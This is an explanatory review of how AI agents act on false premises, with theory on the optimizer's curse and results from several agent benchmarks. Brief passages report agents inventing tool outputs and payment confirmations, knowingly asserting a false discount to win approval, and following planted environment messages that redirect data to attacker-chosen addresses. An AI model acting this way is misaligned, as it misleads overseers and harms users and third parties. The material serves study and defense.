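# How AI agents act on opportunities that do not exist, and how false premises can be caught before action

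## What it means for an agent to act on a false opportunity

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing again. Companies use agents to fix software, book travel, answer customers and buy supplies. Agents sometimes act on false beliefs. One may place a large order because of a discount that no seller offered, or report a security flaw in a program that has none. Acting on these beliefs would bring a benefit if they were true, which distinguishes them from ordinary factual errors. Here, an agent's "belief" means whatever it treats as true in its text and actions, whether or not a model can believe things the way a person does.

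### The agent loop and its premises

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, search, buy, send or edit something. The harness carries out the call and adds the tool output, which is whatever the environment returned, to the end of the prompt. The model then responds to the longer prompt, and the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. The full record of one run, with its reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, is called a trajectory.

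Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of buying forty office chairs within a budget. The agent reasons that one supplier looks cheapest and calls a tool to fetch its price. The tool returns 120 euros a chair, and the agent's next step is to place the order. The order makes sense only if the price still holds, the supplier has forty chairs in stock, and nobody at the company has already bought them. Each of these is a premise, a statement about the world that must be true for the action to do what the agent intends.

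A precondition is a premise precise enough for a program to test. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that tried to import "env" from a module that offers only "Env". A program can look that up before the command runs. The premise that the staff will like the chairs is not a precondition, because no program can look it up.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that cannot observe the true state of its environment at step t, s_t, and so works from a belief state, b_t. Given a goal g, the agent forms a plan p_t = Φ(b_t, g) and turns it into an action a_t = E(b_t, p_t). The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities T(s_t, a_t). The agent therefore chooses its action using b_t, without access to s_t, but the action's effect depends on s_t. If a false premise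 makes b_t differ from s_t, the agent can reason correctly from its belief and still take the wrong action, and it cannot discover the error until a later observation reveals the difference.

### Hallucinated opportunities

A hallucinated opportunity is an agent's false belief that, if true, would make an action worthwhile. The chair purchase can go wrong through at least three kinds of such belief.

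The agent may come to believe that the supplier takes 30% off orders of sixty chairs or more, and order sixty, when the supplier never offered this. Or it may wrongly decide that a competing shop's checkout page accepts negative quantities, so that adding "minus ten" desks would lower the bill. This can be called a phantom vulnerability, and security researchers know it from reports of flaws that do not exist or that nobody can reproduce. An agent that tries to use the imaginary flaw still sends manipulated requests to somebody else's website. In the last form, the false opportunity is a chance to finish the task. The agent writes that the payment has gone through and closes the task, although no tool returned a confirmation. This is an invented tool output, a result that an agent reports or relies on although no tool produced it.

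*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as the wrong actions that come from fabricated or misperceived information. An agent that buys poor chairs because it knows little about furniture has chosen badly but has not hallucinated, so its purchase does not count as acting on a false opportunity.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose the agent sends its manager a purchase request that falsely says, "The supplier is offering 30% off." This false claim could have come about in four ways, which need different remedies.

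The agent may have made up the discount, which no email, web page or tool output mentions. Or it may have misread true evidence, such as a page offering 30% off desks. Zhang and colleagues describe a more damaging misreading. An agent had to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. After writing to the first, Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with the second, Mark Johnson, but got the click command wrong. The screen still clearly showed the chat with Mike, but the agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent him Mark's password.

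The evidence itself can also be false. A price tool may return an out-of-date figure in the right format. An agent that believes the figure has read its record correctly, and the fault lies in the tool. An agent that was better at reading the record would make the same mistake unless it could check the figure against another source.

Finally, the agent may know that there is no discount and write the line anyway, perhaps to get the request approved. This is not strictly a hallucinated opportunity, because only the manager holds a false belief. Fabrication can become less common from one model to the next while knowing falsehood becomes more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, says that the model was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was also less honest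 under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A single score for "false statements" would not have distinguished these two changes.

The trajectory settles some of these questions. If the wrong price appears in a tool output, the agent received false evidence. If nothing in the record resembles the claim, the claim came from the agent. But the record does not show whether an agent that contradicts its own evidence has misread it or is misreporting it. The subject of the claim is little help either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts deceptive outputs into seven categories by subject, and five of them, including claims about the world and about where information came from, occur both with and without a goal behind them. One of Anthropic's classifiers, listed under lying,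 flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On environments the two models had in common, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. It would presumably also flag a model that invented a tool output and then relied on it in good faith.

From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether an agent's false report about a tool is a lie or a careless reading. In one episode, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a maths problem and a tool that returned a wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model stated that the tool had returned 491. The researchers traced the internal features that produced this number and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. Its report drew more strongly on that earlier computation than on the tool output, which suggests that the two sources interfered and that the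 model did not intend to deceive. Right after the number appeared, however, features that the researchers associate with deception became active. When they had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, it wrote lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the false report arose innocently and that the model then recognised it as false. This is suggestive evidence from one episode, since the labels on internal features are interpretations. Gathering it also required access to the model's internals, which most people who run agents do not have.

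*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that deception is hard to identify because one has to establish what the model believes, and a prompt can change that. When the researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they think the prompt had changed its belief about itself. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The same false sentence may therefore be sincere after one prompt and play-acting after another. They suggest placing the model in closely related situations and observing how its behaviour changes, which is more informative than reading a single transcript.

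### Wrong actions, loud and silent

A reader can doubt a wrong sentence before acting on it, but a wrong action takes effect without anyone else having to act on it. Kraishan (2026) writes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that once a model can call tools, its mistakes "no longer stay on the page". After the agent has ordered sixty chairs, the order confirmation is a genuine tool output, and the agent will treat it as a fact in every later step. According to Lin and colleagues, one of the main differences from chatbot errors is that an agent's mistake can spread through many steps and accumulate with other mistakes.

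The damage depends a good deal on whether the environment signals an error. A broken tool call usually produces an error message, a timeout or malformed data, but *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with failures that leave no such trace. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, defines the distinction by outcome. In a clean failure, the action does not take effect and the agent learns of it, whereas in a silent failure the action takes effect wrongly and raises no error.

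The form of an action can determine whether it fails visibly or does silent damage. Althoubi tested 640 edits to real Python files that had changed slightly, for example by a shift of one line. After a one-line shift, edits that specified line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never changed the wrong part of a file. Most of them failed because the quoted text no longer matched, and 17.6% succeeded across all the types of change. After a failed edit, the agent can read the file again and retry.

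Kraishan measured whether agents notice faulty tool results. Six models, all well behind today's best, worked through 24 multi-step tasks while a layer between the agent and its tools injected one fault per run. Three kinds of fault came with an explicit error, and agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of those runs. In the fourth kind, the tool gave no error and returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated that as a problem in 58.8% of runs, compared with 26.8% when nothing was wrong with the call. Adding a prompt instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried it on only two models.

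Agents often fail to recover even when they notice that something is wrong. When a tool disappeared, agents almost always noticed, yet they reached the end state of an undisturbed run only 39.9% of the time, compared with a baseline of 63.3% agreement between two undisturbed runs. Runs with a silently wrong value scored 60.4%, close to that baseline. This score overstates how well they recovered, because the experiment falsified only what the agent read and left the environment intact, so passing a wrong number on to the user did not count against recovery. Even when a call visibly failed because its precondition was false, agents that recovered needed a median of three extra steps in the coding trajectories that Shan and colleagues studied, and in 30.3% of cases the agent never retried successfully.

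Outside the laboratory, silent failures can last until a person notices them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests mostly went on passing. In the worst class of failure, the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. The study covers only one system and one observer, but the chair purchase would probably go unnoticed in the same way, because the shop accepts the order for sixty chairs and charges the full price without any error. An invented payment confirmation is even harder to notice, because there was no call that could have failed.

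### Three checks before the action, and how to score them

Premise verification checks an action's premises against the environment before the action runs. For the chair order, a program would fetch the supplier's current terms and hold the order if they contain no discount.

In a counterfactual check, a tester changes or removes a piece of evidence and sees whether the agent's decision changes. If the agent still orders sixty chairs after the tester deletes the supplier's email from its prompt, the order did not depend on that email.

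Ensemble disagreement uses differences among several samples, instances or models as a sign that a belief is doubtful. If five models read the same correspondence and only one finds a discount in it, the agent should delay the order.

Researchers score such checks by counting. Take 1,000 proposed actions, of which 80 rest on a false premise, and an invented check that flags some of them:

| | Premise false | Premise true |
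|---|---|---|
| Check flags the action | 76 | 92 |
| Check lets it pass | 4 | 828 |

Recall is the share of bad actions that the check catches, 76 of 80, or 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of good actions that it flags, 92 of 920, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are bad, 76 of 168, or 0.45. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Here it is 0.61.

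Precision depends on how common bad actions are, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate. Althoubi's check on shell commands has almost the same recall (0.958) and false-positive rate (0.10) as the invented check, but its precision is 0.975 because four out of five commands in the benchmark are invalid. In the trajectories of Shan and colleagues, about 8% of tool calls had a false precondition, close to the proportion in the table. At that rate, more than half of the alarms from a check with Althoubi's recall and false-positive rate would be false.

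## Theory: why the best-looking option is often a mistaken one

An agent buying forty office chairs compares many offers and takes the one that looks best. Its estimate of each offer contains some error, and the winning offer probably looks best partly because the agent overestimated it. The agent can therefore choose a false bargain even if its estimates are careful and unbiased, and this becomes more likely as it compares more offers.

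### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten suppliers each offer a company a deal with a net value of 0 dollars, because the price equals the value of the goods. The agent estimates the net value of each deal with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 dollars. Each estimate is right on average and has an even chance of falling below zero. The chance that all ten fall below zero is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about one in a thousand, so at least one deal will almost always look profitable even though none is.

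The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The best-looking deal therefore appears to be worth about 15 dollars, and the agent that takes it gains nothing. With three deals the figure would be 8.50 dollars, and with a hundred deals about 25. In general, the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values:

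E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, which weakens when one option really is better than the rest. Their 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When the true values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When they are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54, although the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) When they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07. An agent can therefore choose the right supplier and still badly overestimate the deal's value, which matters if buying nothing is also an option.

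The problem is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest tend to rank highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a study of schools in Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as their share of all schools would predict. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so it varies more by chance. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent of a small school is the offer it knows least about. Biases also differ between options. If an agent consistently reads one supplier's prices as lower than they are, it will keep choosing that supplier.

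### Shrinking the estimate

The Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what one knew about such deals beforehand. Suppose the true values of deals follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the prior), and an estimate x has error variance σ². The best estimate of the deal's true value is then

m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The factor k shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean. If all deals are truly worth 0, as in the example, τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0. If true values instead vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, then k = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and a deal that appears to be worth 15 dollars is worth 3 on average. If the prior is right, this holds even for the deal with the highest estimate, because the other deals' estimates add no further information about its value.

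When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage does not change the ranking, but it can change the decision to buy. If placing an order costs 5 dollars in staff time, a deal that appears to be worth 15 dollars is no longer worth ordering once its estimate shrinks to 3. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the ranking too. A second deal that appears to be worth only 8 dollars, with an error of 2, shrinks to 6.90 and ranks above the first.

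The prior is hard to know. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers used hierarchical models to estimate the spread of true values from the data. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied the problem at Meta, which uses the same online experiments to select product changes and to measure their effects. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on the goal, since picking the best option and predicting its value are different tasks. An agent that may decline every offer needs to do both.

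The same logic applies when the error is yes-or-no, such as an imagined discount, rather than a slightly wrong number. Suppose 1% of supplier emails contain a real discount, and an agent spots all of them but also sees a discount in 1% of the other emails. Among 10,000 emails, it finds 100 real discounts and 99 false ones. It reads 99% of the emails correctly, but only about half of the discounts it finds are real. This share falls as real cases become rarer, which is a particular problem for agents that look for security flaws.

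### Maximization bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After the program receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The formula takes the largest of several noisy estimates and treats it as the value of the new state. This is the optimizer's curse inside a learning rule, and researchers in the field call it maximization bias.

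*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this overestimation with roulette. A program using Q-learning could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a payoff of $0. After updating its estimate of every action 100,000 times, it valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that declined more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, still far from a small loss. Each bet leads back to the same table, so the inflated maximum enters the estimate of every bet, overvaluing them all by almost the same amount. After 100,000 tries of each bet, the program no longer needed the optimism that can help a learner explore untried actions.

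Van Hasselt's remedy, the double estimator, splits the experience into two sets, using one to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the chair example, the agent would choose a deal from one set of estimates and value it from an independent set. The second estimate of the winning deal averages 0 dollars instead of 15, because the new set doesn't contain the errors that made the deal win.

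In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much more quickly than Q-learning. However, it can underestimate the value of the best option, because the option chosen using the first set is sometimes an inferior one. In a second experiment, on a small grid with random rewards, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, even though its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate after 10,000 steps.

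*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that estimation errors from any source can inflate the highest estimated value, and that the bias in Q-learning grows with the number of actions. It also adapted double Q-learning to neural networks by having one network choose the action and another, the target network, evaluate it. But the target network is a periodically updated copy of the first, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy. A second estimate corrects selection errors to the extent that its own errors are independent of the first's. Asking several similar models to judge a belief has the same limitation, because they may share errors.

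### Planners that pursue impossible states

Reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a learned model of their environment can be drawn to states that exist only in the model. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied Dyna, a family of methods that adds simulated steps to real experience. Their "Hallucinated Value Hypothesis" is that an agent learns worse behaviour when it adjusts the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. A simulated state that no real path leads to has an essentially arbitrary value, which experience can never correct.

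BorderWorld is a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that the agent cannot enter. The agent's model was deliberately flawed and wrongly predicted that the agent could step into the border. All initial values were set high. Agents using three versions of Dyna, which adjusted the values of real squares towards those of simulated ones, kept trying to enter the border and collected little reward over 250,000 steps. Agents using two other versions, which adjusted values only towards those of real squares, did not get stuck.

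Because the researchers had set up this failure deliberately, they also tried three standard control tasks in which the model learned from data and made its own errors. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than plain Q-learning, which does not plan. In Cartpole, two of the three did better than Q-learning. Continuing to train the model during the task did not generally remove the problem. Hallucinated low values may be even more persistent, because an agent that avoids a good option never gathers the experience that would correct its mistake.

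*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) examines planners that propose intermediate targets and then try to reach them. It distinguishes targets that could never exist from targets that exist but can't be reached from the agent's current position. In one of the test games, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it cannot drop either item. After the agent has picked up both, a planner may still propose a route through a state in which it has neither. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding errors are pursuing a discount that no supplier ever offered and pursuing a real one that expired yesterday.

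Their remedy keeps the planner unchanged and adds an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each target. If the evaluator predicts that the agent will not arrive in time, the agent rejects the target. An evaluator trained only on targets that the agent reached would not learn to recognize impossible ones, so the researchers also trained it on targets that the planner invented and on states from other episodes.

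About 3% of the targets proposed by one planner, Skipper, were permanently impossible, and 5% were out of reach from the current state. Adding the evaluator reduced the number of plans that relied on such targets, and the agent did better on unfamiliar versions of the game. A second planner, which worked with chains of targets, also improved, as did a Dyna agent that used the evaluator to discard suspect simulated steps.

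The researchers chose these small grid worlds because they could calculate which targets were reachable. The results show that checking proposals can work when the proposer keeps producing false ones. They also show that if the evaluator wrongly rejects a reachable target, it may push the agent towards a riskier one.

### Why training rewards guessing

The bias described so far comes from choosing among estimates. Language models may also learn to answer confidently when they should admit doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

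In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the task of sorting valid statements from plausible errors. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate when one uses the model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so the second term is small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contained no errors. A particular supplier's terms are much more like an obscure birthday than like the capital of France, so an agent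 needs to look them up.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with any chance q above zero of being right has an expected score of q, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper, nine graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. An agent that reports it could not find the fault gets the same score as one that submits a useless repair.

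Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and not answering scores zero, then guessing raises the expected score only when q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L/(1 + L), where q is the probability that the guess is correct. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

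The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers conflicted. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the same precaution improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, where abstaining made no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

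*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to tools. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on maths problems and reward only correct numbers, the model never gets a reward for declining to answer. The paper suggests that the resulting habit of always producing something explains why Yin's earlier experiment linked such training to hallucinated tool use. The paper is interpreting Yin's result here and does not test the cause separately.

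*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that incentives are not the root cause. It argues that a language model represents statistical patterns in text and has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks a basis in fact, so rewarding "I don't know" would only teach the model to produce that phrase in contexts that resemble its training examples. The experimental evidence does not fit the strong form of this claim. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The consistency test by Kalai and colleagues also depends on the models' answers carrying some usable sign of doubt. The argument is more convincing for unfamiliar tasks, since a model that learned to abstain on trivia questions may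 not do so when it misreads a supplier's email.

Access to a search tool does not remove the incentive either. When a search returns nothing conclusive, an all-or-nothing grader still rewards a guess.

### When a check pays

Let p be the probability that an action's premise is true. The action gains G if the premise is true and loses L if it is false, and a check costs c. The agent can act at once, decline, or check first and act only if the premise holds. With a perfect check, the expected values are:

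- act: pG − (1 − p)L
- decline: 0
- check first: pG − c

If p = 0.5, G = 100 dollars and L = 60 dollars, acting at once is worth 50 − 30 = 20 dollars and checking first is worth 50 − c, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 30 dollars. In general, a perfect check is worthwhile if it costs less than both pG, the expected gain an agent would forgo by declining, and (1 − p)L, the expected loss it would risk by acting.

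| Probability that the premise is true | Value of acting at once | Value with a free, perfect check | Most worth paying for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −52 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 90 | 6 |

A check is most valuable at p = L/(G + L), where acting and declining are equally good. When G = 1, this is the same threshold as in the exam with penalties.

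The estimate of p must account for how the agent found the opportunity. The agent that reads emails with 99% accuracy might set p at 0.99 for a discount. A check then appears to be worth only 60 cents, so the agent would refuse to pay 5 dollars for one. But the real probability is about 0.5, and skipping the check loses the agent 25 dollars on average. Overconfidence leads an agent to make bad purchases and to skip the checks that would prevent them. This is a reason to have the surrounding software, rather than the agent, decide when to check.

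Real checks make mistakes. Let R be the check's recall and F its false-positive rate. If the agent acts only when the check lets the action pass, the expected value is

p(1 − F)G − (1 − p)(1 − R)L − c.

Checking first beats acting at once when (1 − p)RL > pFG + c, so the losses the check prevents must exceed the gains it blocks plus its own cost. Checking must also beat declining, so the whole expression must be above zero. The invented check from the previous section had a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. With p = 0.5 and the same gain and loss, it yields 43.50 dollars before its cost. That is 23.50 dollars more than acting at once, so the check is worth using if it costs less than that.

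The same check does harm when nearly all premises are true. At p = 0.92, about the rate in the coding trajectories of Shan and colleagues, it prevents an average of 4.56 dollars in losses per action but blocks 9.20 dollars in gains, so the agent would do better without it even if it were free. A free check would be worth using only if the loss from a false premise exceeded about 121 dollars.

The value of a check depends on what happens after it flags an action. Suppose a person reviews each flagged action, always judges it correctly, and costs 10 dollars per review. The check flags 16.8% of actions, so the reviews cost an average of 1.68 dollars per action, and no good purchase is lost. Compared with acting unchecked, the agent gains 2.88 dollars per action, minus the cost of the automatic check. A cheap, error-prone check can therefore be useful for selecting which actions get a better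 check, even when letting it make the final decision would be harmful.

### What the formulas leave out about language-model agents

The optimizer's curse describes choices from a fixed list of options, each with a numerical estimate. A language-model agent writes its own options and usually attaches no numbers to them. It can invent a discount while considering a single supplier, so its error need not come from comparing options. The experiments on roulette and grid worlds therefore support an analogy with such agents but do not measure how often they go wrong. The formulas also do not account for an agent that reads evidence selectively so that it can continue its task.

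The probability p is hard to estimate. An action usually depends on several premises, and if three independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, all three hold only 73% of the time. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a measured rate, which requires checking a sample of similar past actions. The loss L can be just as uncertain, and it should include harm to other people, such as the owner of a website that the agent attacks because of an imaginary flaw.

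The formulas also treat each action as a single event, but an agent often tries again after a refusal. Suppose a check catches 95% of false premises, and an agent proposes twenty different actions that all rest on false ones. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one proposal gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent then acts on a proposal that the check misjudged, so retrying selects for the check's errors in the same way that choosing the highest of several noisy estimates selects for overestimates.

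## Benchmarks: how often agents act on things that are not there

Whether a check is worth running depends on how often an agent's premises are false. Researchers try to measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In most of the benchmarks below, every task contains a planted trap, such as a missing file or a false notice. A rate of 80% on such a test means that agents fell for 80% of the traps. It is weak evidence of how often their ordinary actions rest on a false premise. Two studies instead counted errors in runs without planted traps. The rates were much lower, at about 8% of tool calls by coding agents and about 6% of customer-service runs.

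### Things assumed to exist

Zhang and colleagues designed MIRAGE-Bench to test agents at moments when they are likely to hallucinate. They distinguish three kinds of unfaithful action. An agent can depart from its instructions, such as by acting on a wish the user never expressed. It can contradict its own history, such as by repeating a step it has already completed. It can also contradict what it observes, such as by clicking a button that is not on the page.

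To find such moments, the researchers ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments and identified six situations that repeatedly led to hallucinations. These include goals that the environment makes impossible, questions that the agent lacks the information to answer, and page changes that fail without an error. When a run reached one of these situations, the researchers saved everything the agent could see at that step. They gave this snapshot to different models and asked each for its next action, so every model saw the same evidence, which was enough for a correct decision. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote variations on the snapshots and also scored the responses. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots in which the model's action clearly relied on something made up or misread.

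In one snapshot, an agent has asked a colleague, Huang Jie, for a company meeting's participant list, and Huang Jie has asked which department organised the meeting. The agent doesn't have this information. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. The invented answer resembles a hallucinated opportunity, because the agent would have got the list if the answer had been right.

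Models from 2024 and early 2025 hallucinated in 29% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 44% (Llama 3.1 70B) of snapshots, excluding two DeepSeek models that could not process the longest ones. The range was 41% to 65% for impossible goals, while pop-up distractions misled no model more than 15% of the time, so the overall rate depends heavily on which traps the benchmark contains. The scoring is also rough. In a sample of 160 responses, o4-mini agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

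*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that plan for household robots notice that an object is missing. The model receives a written task and a list of the objects in the scene, and turns them into formal goals such as "soap inside washing machine". In the 2,574 test prompts, the task and the scene did not match. Some tasks mentioned an absent object in passing. In other prompts, the researchers removed a necessary object from the list, renamed the objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one.

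The models made the most errors in the unrelated scenes. The correct response was to produce no plan, since nothing the task required was there. In VirtualHome, the harder of two simulated environments, GPT-4o's plans included 61% of the absent objects that the researchers asked about. The figure was 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other environment, where tasks describe simple movements such as placing an object under a table, GPT-4o's rate was 10% and the other two models made no such errors.

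Reasoning at length before answering did not reliably help. In the unrelated VirtualHome scenes, where the task required the absent objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash included 62% of them with its reasoning mode on and 47% with it off. When the task mentioned an absent object only in passing, reasoning reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.2%. Both comparisons cover only this model.

Some of the errors that HEAL counts are harmless, such as calling a real object a "bucket" when it is a "pail" in the scene list. In another harmless case, a model was told not to bump into a printer that was not there, and it added the goal of not touching it. A plan can also be wrong even if it mentions only real objects. When asked to turn on a missing washing machine, one model planned to turn on the shower. No robot carried out the plans in the study.

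Chakraborty and colleagues then asked models to revise their plans. In unrelated scenes, general advice to stick to the scene reduced the rate for the small model Llama 3 8B only from 66% to 59%. When the feedback named the missing objects, the rate fell to 25%, so the model still kept a quarter of those objects in its plans.

Shan and colleagues counted false assumptions in ordinary coding runs before they built StateMirror, a program that checks tool calls in advance. They started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and kept at most one failed and one successful run for each software problem. This left 4,398 runs, of which 3,560 failed and 838 succeeded. Automatic rules picked out tool calls that produced an error. Two of the researchers then judged whether a false assumption about the environment was to blame, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595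 of the 120,801 tool calls were hallucinated.

At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. This does not show that the false assumptions caused the failures, partly because failed runs were longer, averaging 30 actions compared with 16. The rates per tool call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

About 43% of the errors involved files and folders, and 42% involved Python modules or the names inside them. Most of the rest were misuses of the agent's own tools, such as calls in the wrong format. When an agent recovered, it used a median of 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it successfully retried the command. When it never retried, it continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task.

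These counts miss any false premise that produced no error. For example, if an agent edits the wrong file but that file exists, the rules don't detect the mistake. The true rate of false premises in these runs was therefore higher than 8%, by an unknown amount.

### False evidence in the environment

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, which tests whether agents check a plausible claim before acting on it. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a web address. A message in the environment says this address is out of use and recommends another. The original address still works, and an agent that follows the message sends the report to an address an attacker chose.

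Each case has a correct path, a false path and some means for the agent to find out which is right. The misleading claim can take five forms in EnvTrustBench. It may sit on a web page, arrive as feedback after an action, give the wrong time window, survive in the agent's stored notes, or come with a downloaded program. The main score is the false-path completion rate, or FPCR, as EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* calls it:

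FPCR = 100 × (runs that complete the false path) / (runs that complete either path)

In spring 2026, Sheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness on 55 cases, running each case five times per combination. Agents completed the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, an FPCR of 83.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness had the lowest rate, 55.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw had the highest, 96.4%. The rate for GPT-5.5 in Codex was 88.7%. The harness also affected the rate, which for Qwen3.6-Plus ranged from 67.3% in Codex to 89.5% in OpenClaw. The project's website gives slightly different figures for several combinations.

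Even the best combination's results varied widely between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 never took the false path when it had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead, but always did when it had to choose a source of billing records. In a migration run the researchers examined, the agent read a downloaded helper program and recognised that running it would overwrite the decision. It then looked up the authoritative records before writing anything.

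Sheng and colleagues point out that the 83% figure comes from a stress test and does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. Their system also wrote the cases in five rounds, using feedback from each round to guide the next, so later traps may have become better at misleading agents. Still, the agents in the test usually failed to make a check that was available to them. The researchers also inspected the code of four open-source harnesses and found that all four could block a command until someone approved it, but none forced the agent to confirm a claim before acting on it.

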